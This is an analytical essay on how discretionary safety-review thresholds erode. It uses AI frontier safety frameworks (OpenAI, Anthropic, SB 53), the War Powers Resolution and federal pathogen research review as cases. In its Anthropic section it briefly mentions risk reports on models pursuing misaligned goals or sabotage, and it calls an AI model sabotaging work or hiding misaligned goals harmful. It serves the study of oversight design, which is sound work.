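# Whether safety reviews tied to discretionary thresholds erode, and which design features prevent it

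## What a threshold-triggered safety review is, and where choice enters

A threshold-triggered safety review is an examination of a risky activity that is required only when the activity meets a stated condition. For example, a factory needs a stricter permit when its yearly emissions exceed a set tonnage. A laboratory sends a proposal to a safety committee when the work falls into a listed class. An AI company adds safeguards to a new model if the model is found to be capable of helping with a serious cyberattack. Activities that don't meet the condition go ahead without the review, because reviewing everything is slow and expensive and most activities carry little risk.

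A threshold-triggered safety review is required when a case meets a set condition, called the trigger. The person or body that decides whether the case meets it is the decider. Some triggers, such as a weight limit, require almost no judgement. Others require the decider to judge what an experiment might produce or what software can do, and the decider often works for the organisation that would bear the expense and delay of a review. A threshold is discretionary when the party it would constrain can choose whether to declare it crossed, how to measure it, or how to stay clear of it. The concern is that reviews tied to such thresholds will erode, meaning that they remain formally required while fewer cases reach them, reviewers look less closely, or their findings stop changing what happens.

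AI developers have built some of the newest reviews of this kind. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and a capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and all twelve have terms for updating the policy itself. These policies were voluntary at first, but since January 2026 a California statute, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has required large developers to publish a framework and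 follow it.

### The five elements, in OpenAI's framework

Any threshold-triggered safety review has a trigger, a measurement that feeds the trigger, a decider, a consequence, and a rule for exceptions and revisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) sets out all five in some detail. It leaves room for a good deal of choice, although it looks at first like a set of tripwires.

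OpenAI's triggers cover three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), with two levels for each. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it opens a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if, among other possibilities, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Someone has to judge how many systems count as "many". One trigger, for Critical self-improvement ability, is closer to an observable fact. A model meets it by producing a generation's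 worth of progress in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024. But the speed-up must last for several months before it counts, and OpenAI itself labels this a lagging indicator.

A model must also fall within the framework's scope before anyone compares it with a threshold. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. It also covers agents used only inside the company if they represent a "substantial increase in the capability frontier", and minor updates if their capabilities have risen unexpectedly and significantly. The test for minor updates is somewhat circular, because OpenAI has to evaluate an update to learn whether it has gained unexpected abilities. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, decides ambiguous cases.

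OpenAI uses two kinds of evaluation to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Scalable Evaluations are automated tests with indicative thresholds set in advance, and every covered model takes them before deployment. Testers use the strongest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps). Even so, OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Deep Dives are slower and may include attacks by human experts, outside evaluations or laboratory studies; they happen when the advisory group wants more evidence. The finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the indicative threshold can lead either to a declaration that the model has crossed the capability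 threshold or to a request for more research. This discretion is reasonable because automated tests can be wrong in both directions and the group should be able to overrule a faulty one, but it also lets the group overrule a test that works.

The design depends most on the company's good faith in its choice of who decides. The advisory group recommends, and OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, which it may renew. It can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse them, but the document does not make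 a launch wait for the committee's approval, so this oversight works only if the committee actually examines the decisions.

If a model is found to have reached High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it, as well as security controls during development. The advisory group judges what is sufficient, and the long appendix of possible safeguards is expressly illustrative. At Critical, safeguards are also required during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In all three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had specified none, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The halt is mandatory, but its length depends on how quickly OpenAI writes its own standard.

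OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI made an announcement, but OpenAI itself judges the risk. The document has no separate procedure for a waiver, meaning a recorded permission to proceed despite an unmet safety requirement. Leadership's power to accept residual risk could serve some of the same purpose, though. Revisions of the framework, like launches, go from the advisory group to Leadership. A rewrite was under way by August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier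 RL Training*.

Companies can also use discretion to be more cautious. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The finding was preliminary, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, but OpenAI still paused Astra work that did not meet its tighter security requirements. It formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. The 2025 framework has no general rule that doubt counts as a crossing, though it asks for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so OpenAI was using its discretion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had described this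 habit in May as something the company had done "out of an abundance of caution". The habit is useful, but OpenAI could drop it with less public attention than it could drop a rule.

### What SB 53 requires

California's law makes the promise a legal duty but leaves most of the choices to the developer. It applies in full to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires such a company to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses its thresholds, applies mitigations, uses third parties and manages risk from internal use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change,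 with a justification, within 30 days. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Counsel Stack, *California Statutes*, 2025). California's Attorney General enforces the law (Mondaq).

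The law's own trigger is based on countable quantities, operations and dollars. But the developer defines the thresholds inside the framework, measures its models against them and may revise them if it publishes a reason. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill's approach "very light-touch", which seems right about these thresholds.

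OpenAI has designated its newer Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, although OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The newer document refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on deployment. A breach of the Frontier Governance Framework would clearly fall under the statute, but it is less certain whether a breach of the Preparedness Framework alone would.

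### Measuring erosion

A safety review process erodes when its coverage, depth or change rate falls over time. Coverage is the share of eligible cases that get a review. A case is eligible if the facts meet the trigger, regardless of what the decider declared. Depth is how thoroughly reviewers examine each case. The change rate is the share of reviews that alter the outcome by stopping a project, delaying it or adding a safeguard.

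Suppose that an organisation has 100 eligible cases a year, and that its review develops as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible cases | 100 | 100 |
| Cases the decider declares eligible | 80 | 60 |
| Cases reviewed | 80 | 60 |
| Average hours per review | 50 | 30 |
| Reviews that change the outcome | 20 | 6 |

Coverage has dropped from 80% to 60%, and the change rate from 25% to 10%. Out of 100 cases, the review therefore changed 20 in the first year (100 × 0.80 × 0.25) and 6 in the fifth (100 × 0.60 × 0.10). The fifth-year figure would have been 15 if only coverage had fallen, and 8 if only the change rate had. The larger problem in this organisation is that reviews lead to changes much less often, so sending more cases to the same reviewers would not help much.

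In both years, the second row shows that the organisation reviewed every case it had declared eligible, so its annual report can truthfully claim a review rate of 100%. The missing cases, 20 in one year and 40 in the other, appear nowhere. The basic difficulty in studying discretionary thresholds is that whoever decides which cases are eligible also controls the denominator of the review rate. OpenAI's public commitments have the same gap. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope and results of testing for major deployments, and it keeps internal records of the advisory group's decisions, but it does not commit to publishing a list of the models and updates it judged out of scope.

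The other two quantities can mislead as well. If the decider sends only the 40 most alarming cases to review in year 5, and reviewers change 16 of them, the change rate rises from 25% to 40%. Review then appears stronger, even though the number of cases it changes has fallen from 20 to 16. A falling change rate can also be a good sign, if project teams have learned what reviewers object to and fix it before review.

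The hours spent on a review are a poor measure of its depth, because a shorter test can catch the same problems as a longer one. OpenAI adopted automated evaluations partly because it was releasing models more often, and it plans periodic Deep Dives to check whether they miss anything. A direct measure of depth would be the share of planted faults that reviewers find in year 1 and again in year 5.

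### Erosion and its look-alikes

A review that covered 20 of 100 eligible cases in its first year and still does has been weak from the start, but it has not eroded. It needs a new design. If a review has eroded, the organisation can look for what changed and try to reverse it. Telling the two apart requires first-year figures, which are hard to reconstruct if the organisation did not count eligible cases at the time.

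Erosion is harder to distinguish from a case where someone relaxed the threshold because the risk proved smaller. Suppose research shows that 40 of the 100 cases are harmless, and the organisation raises its threshold to leave them out. Judged by the old threshold, coverage is now 60%, as in the table. To find out whether the excluded cases are in fact harmless, one would have to keep applying the old criterion to new cases, so that the excluded ones stay visible, and then have reviewers who took no part in the exclusion examine a random sample of the excluded cases by the year-1 standard.

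Suppose they examine a random sample of 20 of the 40 excluded cases. If those 40 were as risky as the year-1 cases, about ten would need changes, and the sample would miss all ten less than once in 4,000 draws. Finding no cases that needed changes would therefore refute the claim that the risk had not changed. It would not show that all 40 were safe. If two of them needed changes, the sample would miss both about a quarter of the time, which is a serious weakness where a single bad case could be catastrophic.

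Accident records are of limited use for judging whether a threshold is safe, at least for the harms that OpenAI's framework addresses. Events that kill thousands of people are so rare that several years without one are compatible with either a safe threshold or a reckless one. The order of events is better evidence of why a threshold moved. The innocent explanation is more plausible if the evidence of lower risk existed before the change, and less plausible if the organisation looked for that evidence only after a project had reached the old threshold. SB 53 will help a little, because it requires developers to publish a justification for each material change within 30 days. However, the developer writes that justification itself and may write it after making the change.

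## Why the person who can trigger a review may choose not to

The decider usually pays for a review, while other people get most of the protection. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how far this can move the decider's choice from the one that would be best for society.

A project has a serious flaw with probability p. If nobody finds the flaw, it costs society L, and the decider bears a share s of that loss, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. A review costs C and always finds the flaw if there is one. Finding it forces a pause that costs K, after which the project is safe. The decider pays C and K in full.

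Without a review, society's expected loss is pL. With one, society loses C for certain and K with probability p, so its expected loss is C + pK. Society therefore gains from a review if p(L − K) exceeds C. The decider counts only its own share of the harm, s, so it gains only if p(sL − K) exceeds C. The flaw probability above which a review is worthwhile is C/(L − K) for society and C/(sL − K) for the decider. With L = 100, s = 0.2 and C = 1, the cut-offs are as follows.

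| Cost of the forced pause (K) | Society gains from review if p is above | The decider gains if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% |
| 15 | about 1.2% | 20% |
| 25 | about 1.3% | never |

Suppose that a project has a 10% chance of a flaw and that K is 15. Society expects to lose 10 without a review and 2.5 with one. The decider expects to lose 2 without a review and 2.5 with one, so it skips the review. This saves the decider 0.5 and leaves society worse off by 7.5. A decider that looks after its own interests will make this choice even if it is honest and estimates the risk correctly.

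The pause matters much more to the decider than to society because K comes off 100 for society but off only 20 for the decider. If K is above 19, the decider won't trigger a review even for a project it knows is flawed. If K is above 20, it would turn down even a free review, so subsidising reviews would achieve nothing.

A harsher sanction behind a discretionary trigger can therefore reduce the number of reviews. If a regulator thinks pauses are too short and lengthens them, so that K rises from 15 to 25, the rules become stricter on paper, but the decider stops submitting projects with a flaw probability above 20%, the only ones it had been submitting. This applies to sanctions that follow a bad finding. A penalty for failing to seek a review has the opposite effect, provided someone can detect the failure. Making the decider liable for more of the harm also helps. If s rises to 0.5, the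 decider's cut-off at K = 15 falls from 20% to about 3%.

The model is crude, and some of its simplifications understate the problem. Real reviews miss things, and if a review finds only half of all flaws, both cut-offs double. The model also counts all of K as a loss to society, although some of it may be a rival's gain, such as customers who switch during the pause. And a company can't lose more than everything it owns, so its share of the harm shrinks as the possible disaster grows. But deciders may care about the victims, or fear disgrace if people learn they kept quiet about a suspected flaw. Either motive would make them behave as if s were higher. Nobody knows the right value of s for an AI developer, so the table is better evidence of the direction of the pressures than of their strength.

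### How a rival changes the calculation

A company may sincerely promise to trigger reviews and yet no longer want to years later. Suppose it makes the promise when no competitor is close, so it would lose only 5 from a pause. Its cut-off is then about 7%, and it would willingly review a project with a 10% chance of a flaw. Later a rival draws level. A pause would now let the rival take customers and staff, so K rises to 15. The review also takes time, which has become more valuable, so C rises to 2. The company's cut-off is now 40%, while society's is still only about 2.4%.

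Economists call a related problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the best plan to announce may not be the best plan to carry out when the time comes. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a government that wants people to stay off a flood plain. It should promise never to pay flood relief, but once people have built houses there and the river has risen, paying relief is the kinder choice. Builders can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise, and they build. Even a well-meaning government may therefore end up with a worse result than if it had committed in advance to refusing relief. *Time Consistency*, from the blog Money and Banking, applies the same reasoning to bank regulation.

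A safety promise has a similar structure. Much of its benefit to the company comes early, when employees join, customers sign up and legislators hold off on regulation because they believe it. The company has to make the sacrifice later, when a model reaches the threshold, and by then those people have already acted. The comparison isn't exact, because in the flood case only the date has to change, whereas here the rival has also given the company more to lose by keeping its promise. But both effects make the company less willing to keep it, and the company can foresee both when it makes the promise.

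A rival can also reduce what society gains from a pause. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a serious point, because a pause does little good if someone else releases an equally dangerous product a month later. However, with K at 15 and C at 2, reviewing a project with a 10% chance of a flaw still benefits society as long as a pause would avert more than 35 of the 100 units of harm. The lost safety research would raise that figure by an amount that is very hard to estimate. A rival can therefore justify some extra reluctance to review, but it raises the decider's own cut-off much faster than society's.

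The commercial stakes are large. In mid-February 2026, a week after Anthropic announced raising $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a balancing act between keeping to the company's mission and surviving (Fortune, 2026).

### When discretion is worth granting

Rule-makers may still have good reason to leave the decision with the decider, who often knows far more about the project than they do. A fixed rule makes no use of that knowledge. Delegation theory, which Bengt Holmström began in the 1970s, studies the trade-off between using an agent's knowledge and limiting the effects of his bias. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) models a principal who has to rely on a better-informed but biased agent and can't pay or fine him according to what he chooses. She can only fix the set of permitted choices and let him pick his favourite.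 The paper shows that if their preferences are close enough, the best set is an unbroken range, within which the agent may do as he likes.

In the simple setting that Holmström studied, suppose that the right strictness of a safeguard is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The decider knows the right level and the rule-maker doesn't, but the decider always prefers a safeguard one point laxer. Let the damage be the square of the error, so that large errors count for much more than small ones. If the rule-maker fixes the level at 5 for every case, the average damage is about 8.3. If she gives the decider complete freedom, it is 1. The best arrangement is to let the decider choose any level of at least 1, which lowers the average to about 0.9. In this example, the decider's knowledge reduces the damage much more than its bias adds to it.

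If the decider instead wants safeguards four points laxer, complete freedom produces average damage of 16, about twice as much as the fixed rule. The best floor is then 4, and even with that floor the decider's knowledge only reduces the damage to about 7.5. If the decider wants safeguards five points laxer, the best floor is 5 and the decider chooses 5 every time, as it would under a fixed rule.

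The case for discretion thus depends on how biased the decider is, and the cost model suggests that the same decider becomes more biased as a bad finding becomes more costly. The decider's cut-off is four percentage points from society's when a bad finding costs nothing, and almost nineteen points away when it costs 15. So it can make sense to trust a company's judgement about which cheap safeguards to add, but not about whether to halt its most important product.

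Delegation theory also assumes that someone other than the decider sets the limits and can hold to them. A company that writes its own safety framework is both principal and agent, and it can lower any floor it sets, which makes the floor a weak constraint. The theory further assumes that the decider knows the answer, or at least knows it much better than anyone else. AI developers do know more about their models than outsiders do, but their tests often leave them unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. This uncertainty weakens the case for deferring to them, because a biased decider has more room to favor the answer it prefers when the evidence is unclear.

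### Anthropic's account of its own incentive

Anthropic's recent history allows a partial test of the cost model. In 2023, the company published the first frontier safety framework, which matched capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could clear a model for deployment either by finding that it was far enough from the thresholds or by putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirming that the model needed nothing stronger. A company that can't afford the required safeguards can deploy only if it finds that its model is far enough from the thresholds, so it has a strong reason to reach that finding.

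On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one that no longer committed it to pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that the company justified the change partly by pointing to incentives. Declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. This is the same mechanism as in the cost model, described here by the company that makes the decision.

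The official announcement is more guarded. In it, Anthropic (2026) describes the requirements at the higher levels as very hard for one company to meet alone, and cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the most demanding security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic also describes a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. It doesn't mention a motive for keeping quiet, but one follows fairly directly if crossing a threshold brings requirements the company can't meet and the evidence of crossing it is ambiguous.

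If the cost model is right, Anthropic should have adopted safeguards when it was unsure of the risk and they were cheap, and declined them when it was unsure and they were expensive. The first half of this prediction fits. By 2025 its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the tests didn't show that it was high. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 anyway, at what it calls reasonable cost. It also supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

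The evidence for the second half is much weaker. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the policy changed, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Doubt therefore led to a finding of "not crossed", as expected under the theoretical model when the consequence of crossing is burdensome. But the consequence here doesn't look very burdensome. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have obliged Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had mitigated the risks of models pursuing misaligned goals. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had promised one for every later model clearly more capable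 than Opus 4.5. So this decision may well have reflected an honest view of the evidence.

If fear of a pause had been holding back bad news, Anthropic's assessments should have become more pessimistic once the change of policy removed that fear. Instead, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, judged Opus 4.6 to be "far from" fully automating research and development in key domains. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no issues with how Anthropic had presented the available evidence, but said the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. This is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic had been suppressing an alarming judgement, although assessments under the two policies are not directly comparable because the new one sets a higher threshold for automated research. A later report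 did raise Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic may have been speaking more freely, or its models may simply have become more dangerous.

Anthropic's testimony is good evidence that the incentive existed and that people at the company noticed it. Outsiders could have guessed from the policy's text that the incentive existed, but not whether anyone inside felt it. The testimony doesn't show that Anthropic ever withheld a declaration it believed to be true, and neither the company nor Williams and Freund claim that it did. It also can't show how often the incentive decided a close case, since a decider who leans slightly towards the convenient answer may not notice. The admission is embarrassing about the past, but it isn't quite a confession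 against interest, because it also helped to justify a policy that requires less of the company. The testimony also comes from only one developer. OpenAI declared its Astra model Critical in 2026 despite the disruption to its own work, so the incentive doesn't always prevent a declaration.

Critics drew a harsher lesson than Anthropic did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi endorsed another commenter's argument that if a company can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in self-governance has failed. He added that the failure was graceful because the company had noticed it. He accepted that risk reports are likely to be more honest if they can't block a release, but objected that the new policy had no check that a model must pass before deployment.

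Both of his points about the reports seem right, and the cost model can combine them. Suppose a regulator replaces the pause costing 15 with a milder remedy that costs 2 but prevents only 60% of the harm. The decider's cut-off for triggering a review falls from a 20% chance of a flaw to 10%. For a project with a 15% chance of a flaw, the decider now triggers the review, and society's expected loss falls from 15 to 7.3. For a project with a 30% chance, the decider would have triggered the review under either rule, so the milder remedy raises society's expected loss from 5.5 to 13.6. Softening the consequence therefore reduces the expected loss from moderately risky projects that would otherwise escape review, but increases it for the most dangerous ones, which the decider would have submitted anyway.

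## Describing an action so that the review does not apply

A decision-maker can avoid a review, without breaking the rule or getting it changed, by describing its action as something the rule doesn't cover. For example, a government may say that its air strikes are not "hostilities", a research funder may say that an experiment is not "reasonably anticipated" to make a virus more dangerous, and an AI company may say that its new model is not a "frontier" model.

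This route is easy to take, because classifying an action often requires no vote, outside signature or written reasons. It is also hard to distinguish from honest classification, because fair-minded people will disagree about which cases fall at the margins of a word like "hostilities". A decider that settles every doubtful case in its own favour can keep most of them away from review without saying anything clearly false.

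### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in November 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to give itself a share in decisions to send American forces into conflict. Here the review is a debate and vote in Congress, and the decider is the president. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*, a history by Congress's own research staff, describes the procedure as follows.

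1. When the president sends forces abroad without a declaration of war, section 4(a) may require a report to Congress within 48 hours. Paragraph (1) applies if the forces enter hostilities, or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. Paragraph (2) applies if they enter a foreign country equipped for combat, with exceptions for tasks such as supply and training. Paragraph (3) applies if they substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already there.
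2. A report under paragraph (1) starts a 60-day limit. The president must then end the operation unless Congress has authorised it, extended the limit or become unable to meet because of an attack on the country. The president can add 30 days by certifying that the troops need them to withdraw safely.
3. A report under paragraph (2) or (3) starts no limit.

Every report must give the circumstances, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration of the operation. The president doesn't have to identify which paragraph of the law required the report, and can therefore tell Congress about a battle while leaving open whether the 60 days have begun.

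Presidents submitted 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, and only one cited section 4(a)(1). That report, the only one that clearly started the limit, concerned the *Mayaguez*, a ship seized in 1975. By the time Congress received the report, the operation was over and American forces had left the area. The other 167 covered actions ranging from embassy evacuations to the 2003 war with Iraq.

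In *War Powers Resolution Reporting*, Bridgeman (2020) instead read the reports in the same record and coded what they described, whichever paragraph they cited.

| | Congressional Research Service | Bridgeman |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1975 to March 2017 | 1973 to the end of 2019 |
| Reports counted | All those made as a result of the Resolution | Unclassified 48-hour reports only |
| Total | 168 | 105 |
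| Connected with hostilities | 1 (cites section 4(a)(1)) | 38 (describe actual or imminent hostilities) |

Bridgeman's total is smaller even though it covers a longer period, probably because she left out follow-up reports. The Resolution requires an update at least every six months while a reported deployment continues, so one long operation can produce many documents. The figures of 1 and 38 differ because the first is a count of what presidents cited and the second is a count of what they described.

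Presidents did not dodge the limit in all 37 cases. Congress had authorised some of the operations, including both wars against Iraq, so the limit did not matter for those. Others ended within days. But the comparison shows that the paragraph a president cites is almost useless as a guide to whether there was fighting. Presidents can also treat a long confrontation as a series of separate events. Six of President Reagan's reports concerned clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988, and if each clash counts as a separate event, each ended long before its own 60 days had passed.

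### Why the backup clause failed

The drafters had foreseen that a president might not file the right report. Under section 5(b), the time limit starts when a report "is submitted or is required to be submitted", whichever is earlier, so leaving out the citation does not legally prevent the limit from starting. *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) repeats this reading.

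In practice, someone has to establish that the president owed Congress a report under paragraph (1), and that depends on what "hostilities" means. The Resolution doesn't define the word. According to the House committee report on the bill, the drafters chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because it was broader, and meant it to include a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but the danger of fighting was clear and present. The executive branch has read the word much more narrowly.

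The clause took the decision away from the president without assigning it to anyone specific. The courts have declined to settle such disputes in recent decades. Congress can make the finding itself, as it did in 1983 when it passed a law determining that section 4(a)(1) had become operative in Lebanon on 29 August of that year. That was the only time Congress did so in the period that the Congressional Research Service covered. The Service found that in several other cases the president, Congress and the courts were all unwilling to start or enforce the procedure.

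It has also become harder for Congress to overrule the president's description of events. The Resolution originally let Congress order forces home by a concurrent resolution, which a president can't veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar device in an unrelated case, and Congress created a parallel procedure that uses a joint resolution, which a president can veto. The full Senate first passed one under that procedure about 35 years later, in December 2018, on the war in Yemen. If the president vetoes a joint resolution, opponents need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

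Later administrations have narrowed the word further. In June 2011, when the American air campaign in Libya was past its sixtieth day, the Obama administration told Congress that the campaign did not amount to hostilities because it involved no American ground troops and little exchange of fire. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. It had notified Congress of the first strike in September. According to The Washington Post, as the 60 days ran out, a senior Justice Department lawyer told members of Congress that the strikes were not hostilities because American personnel were firing from a safe distance. Under both arguments, whether an operation counts as hostilities depends largely on the danger to American forces, so the Resolution covers less as weapons improve. Bridgeman pointed out in 2020 that drones and other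 remote operations could avoid the Resolution's triggers as the executive branch read them.

The 60-day limit was weak from the start, since in the four decades on record no president after 1975 cited the paragraph that starts it. The narrowing of "hostilities" weakened it further, and this counts as erosion because it removed long bombing campaigns from the cases the limit could cover. The duty to report has lasted much better. Bridgeman found that every president after Nixon appears to have largely complied with it. This pattern fits the cost model well, because reporting is a small burden for a president, whereas starting the 60-day limit could force him to end the operation.

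Some administrations have argued that the 60-day limit infringes the president's constitutional powers, at least in certain situations. A president who believes this has a principled reason not to start the clock, unrelated to avoiding a vote. But other administrations accepted that Congress may impose such a limit, and they didn't cite section 4(a)(1) either.

### The review of research on enhanced pathogens

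An American government safety review depended on an even vaguer phrase. In 2011, two publicly funded projects on the bird flu virus H5N1 alarmed many scientists by altering the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which are a common stand-in for people in flu research. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and certain coronaviruses more transmissible or more harmful. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced the pause in December 2017 with a review known as P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight). No other department set up such a review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

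The HHS framework defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It counts as enhanced if someone has increased its ability to spread or cause disease. The review excluded natural pathogens, however dangerous, as well as surveillance work and some vaccine development.

A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. The agency considering funding it then asked whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen. If the agency thought so, it referred the proposal to a group of HHS officials, who weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation that the agency could reject. More importantly, the group could examine only the proposals the agency sent it, so the agency that wanted to fund the research also decided whether the group would review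 it.

The group reviewed four projects in all, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* by ASPR, the part of HHS that coordinates the reviews. All four came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

- The two projects referred in 2018 were studies of bird flu. The group approved both with changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks.
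- One project referred in 2019 also concerned influenza. ASPR's account is that the group found the enhanced-pathogen part unacceptable as proposed, and NIH paid only for the rest.
- The group found the enhanced-pathogen work in a project referred in 2024 unacceptable too. NIH funded none of that project.

*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives a different account of the 2019 case. In GAO's account, the group judged the project acceptable with extra safeguards, and NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. In both accounts, the dangerous part did not go ahead with this funding, but the outcome of one review in four is unclear from the official record.

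NIH had first funded the two projects from 2018 in 2013, and they reached the group because the 2014 pause had applied to them. Agencies therefore referred only two new proposals between the end of 2017 and 2024. When the pause began, NIH had identified 21 projects with affected experiments. The fall from 21 to 4 doesn't prove that eligible projects escaped review, because the later definition was narrower and researchers may have stopped proposing such work. But it is reason enough to examine the list of proposals that NIH considered and did not refer.

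### What the auditors found

GAO's main finding in 2023 was that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that the phrase could mean either that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not to result or that it was certain to. An experiment with a 60% chance of producing such a pathogen would go to review only under the first reading. HHS officials agreed that the wording left room for subjective interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, although the NIH institute that made the referrals had written its own guidance on how to apply them.

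That guidance told staff to err on the side of inclusion, and the institute had its own committee check what programme officers flagged. This is some evidence against deliberate evasion. Still, nobody outside could confirm that staff had followed the guidance. HHS did not publish who sat on the departmental group or how it applied its criteria. Officials said that staff had received threats and that proposals contained confidential ideas. These are fair reasons to withhold names and details, but not totals.

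The best-known dispute concerns a grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, for work on bat coronaviruses done partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that the framework did not cover the grant because the newly found bat viruses had not been shown to infect people, so they did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen. It also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to humans. Critics thought the grant should have gone to review. Defenders of the grant replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the altered versions had gained no new ability.

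The grant was meant to find out how likely such viruses were to emerge as a threat, and NIH's argument for keeping it out of review relied partly on the lack of an answer. That argument may have been sound in this case, but if missing evidence counts in favour of exclusion, the least understood work will be among the easiest to exclude. NIH did supervise the grant. After a progress report described new hybrid viruses, the agency required the researchers to stop if those viruses grew by more than a set amount. How the COVID-19 pandemic began is a separate question and remains unresolved.

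GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that, as of December 2025, HHS had still not carried out the 2023 recommendations on the review. It also contains the nearest thing to a denominator, a statement by NIH officials that the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving certain listed pathogens and toxins from December 2017 to June 2024.

The number of eligible projects is unknown, so the share that was reviewed is unknown too. Comparing the four reviews with several hundred projects a year would be misleading, because most work with a listed pathogen may do nothing to enhance it, the same project can appear in several years, and the framework could also apply to pathogens that were not on the list. Four reviews would cover 80% of the eligible projects if there were five and 10% if there were forty, and the published record is consistent with either number.

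The group changed something in all four projects it saw, but one would also expect this if only the most obviously dangerous proposals reached it.

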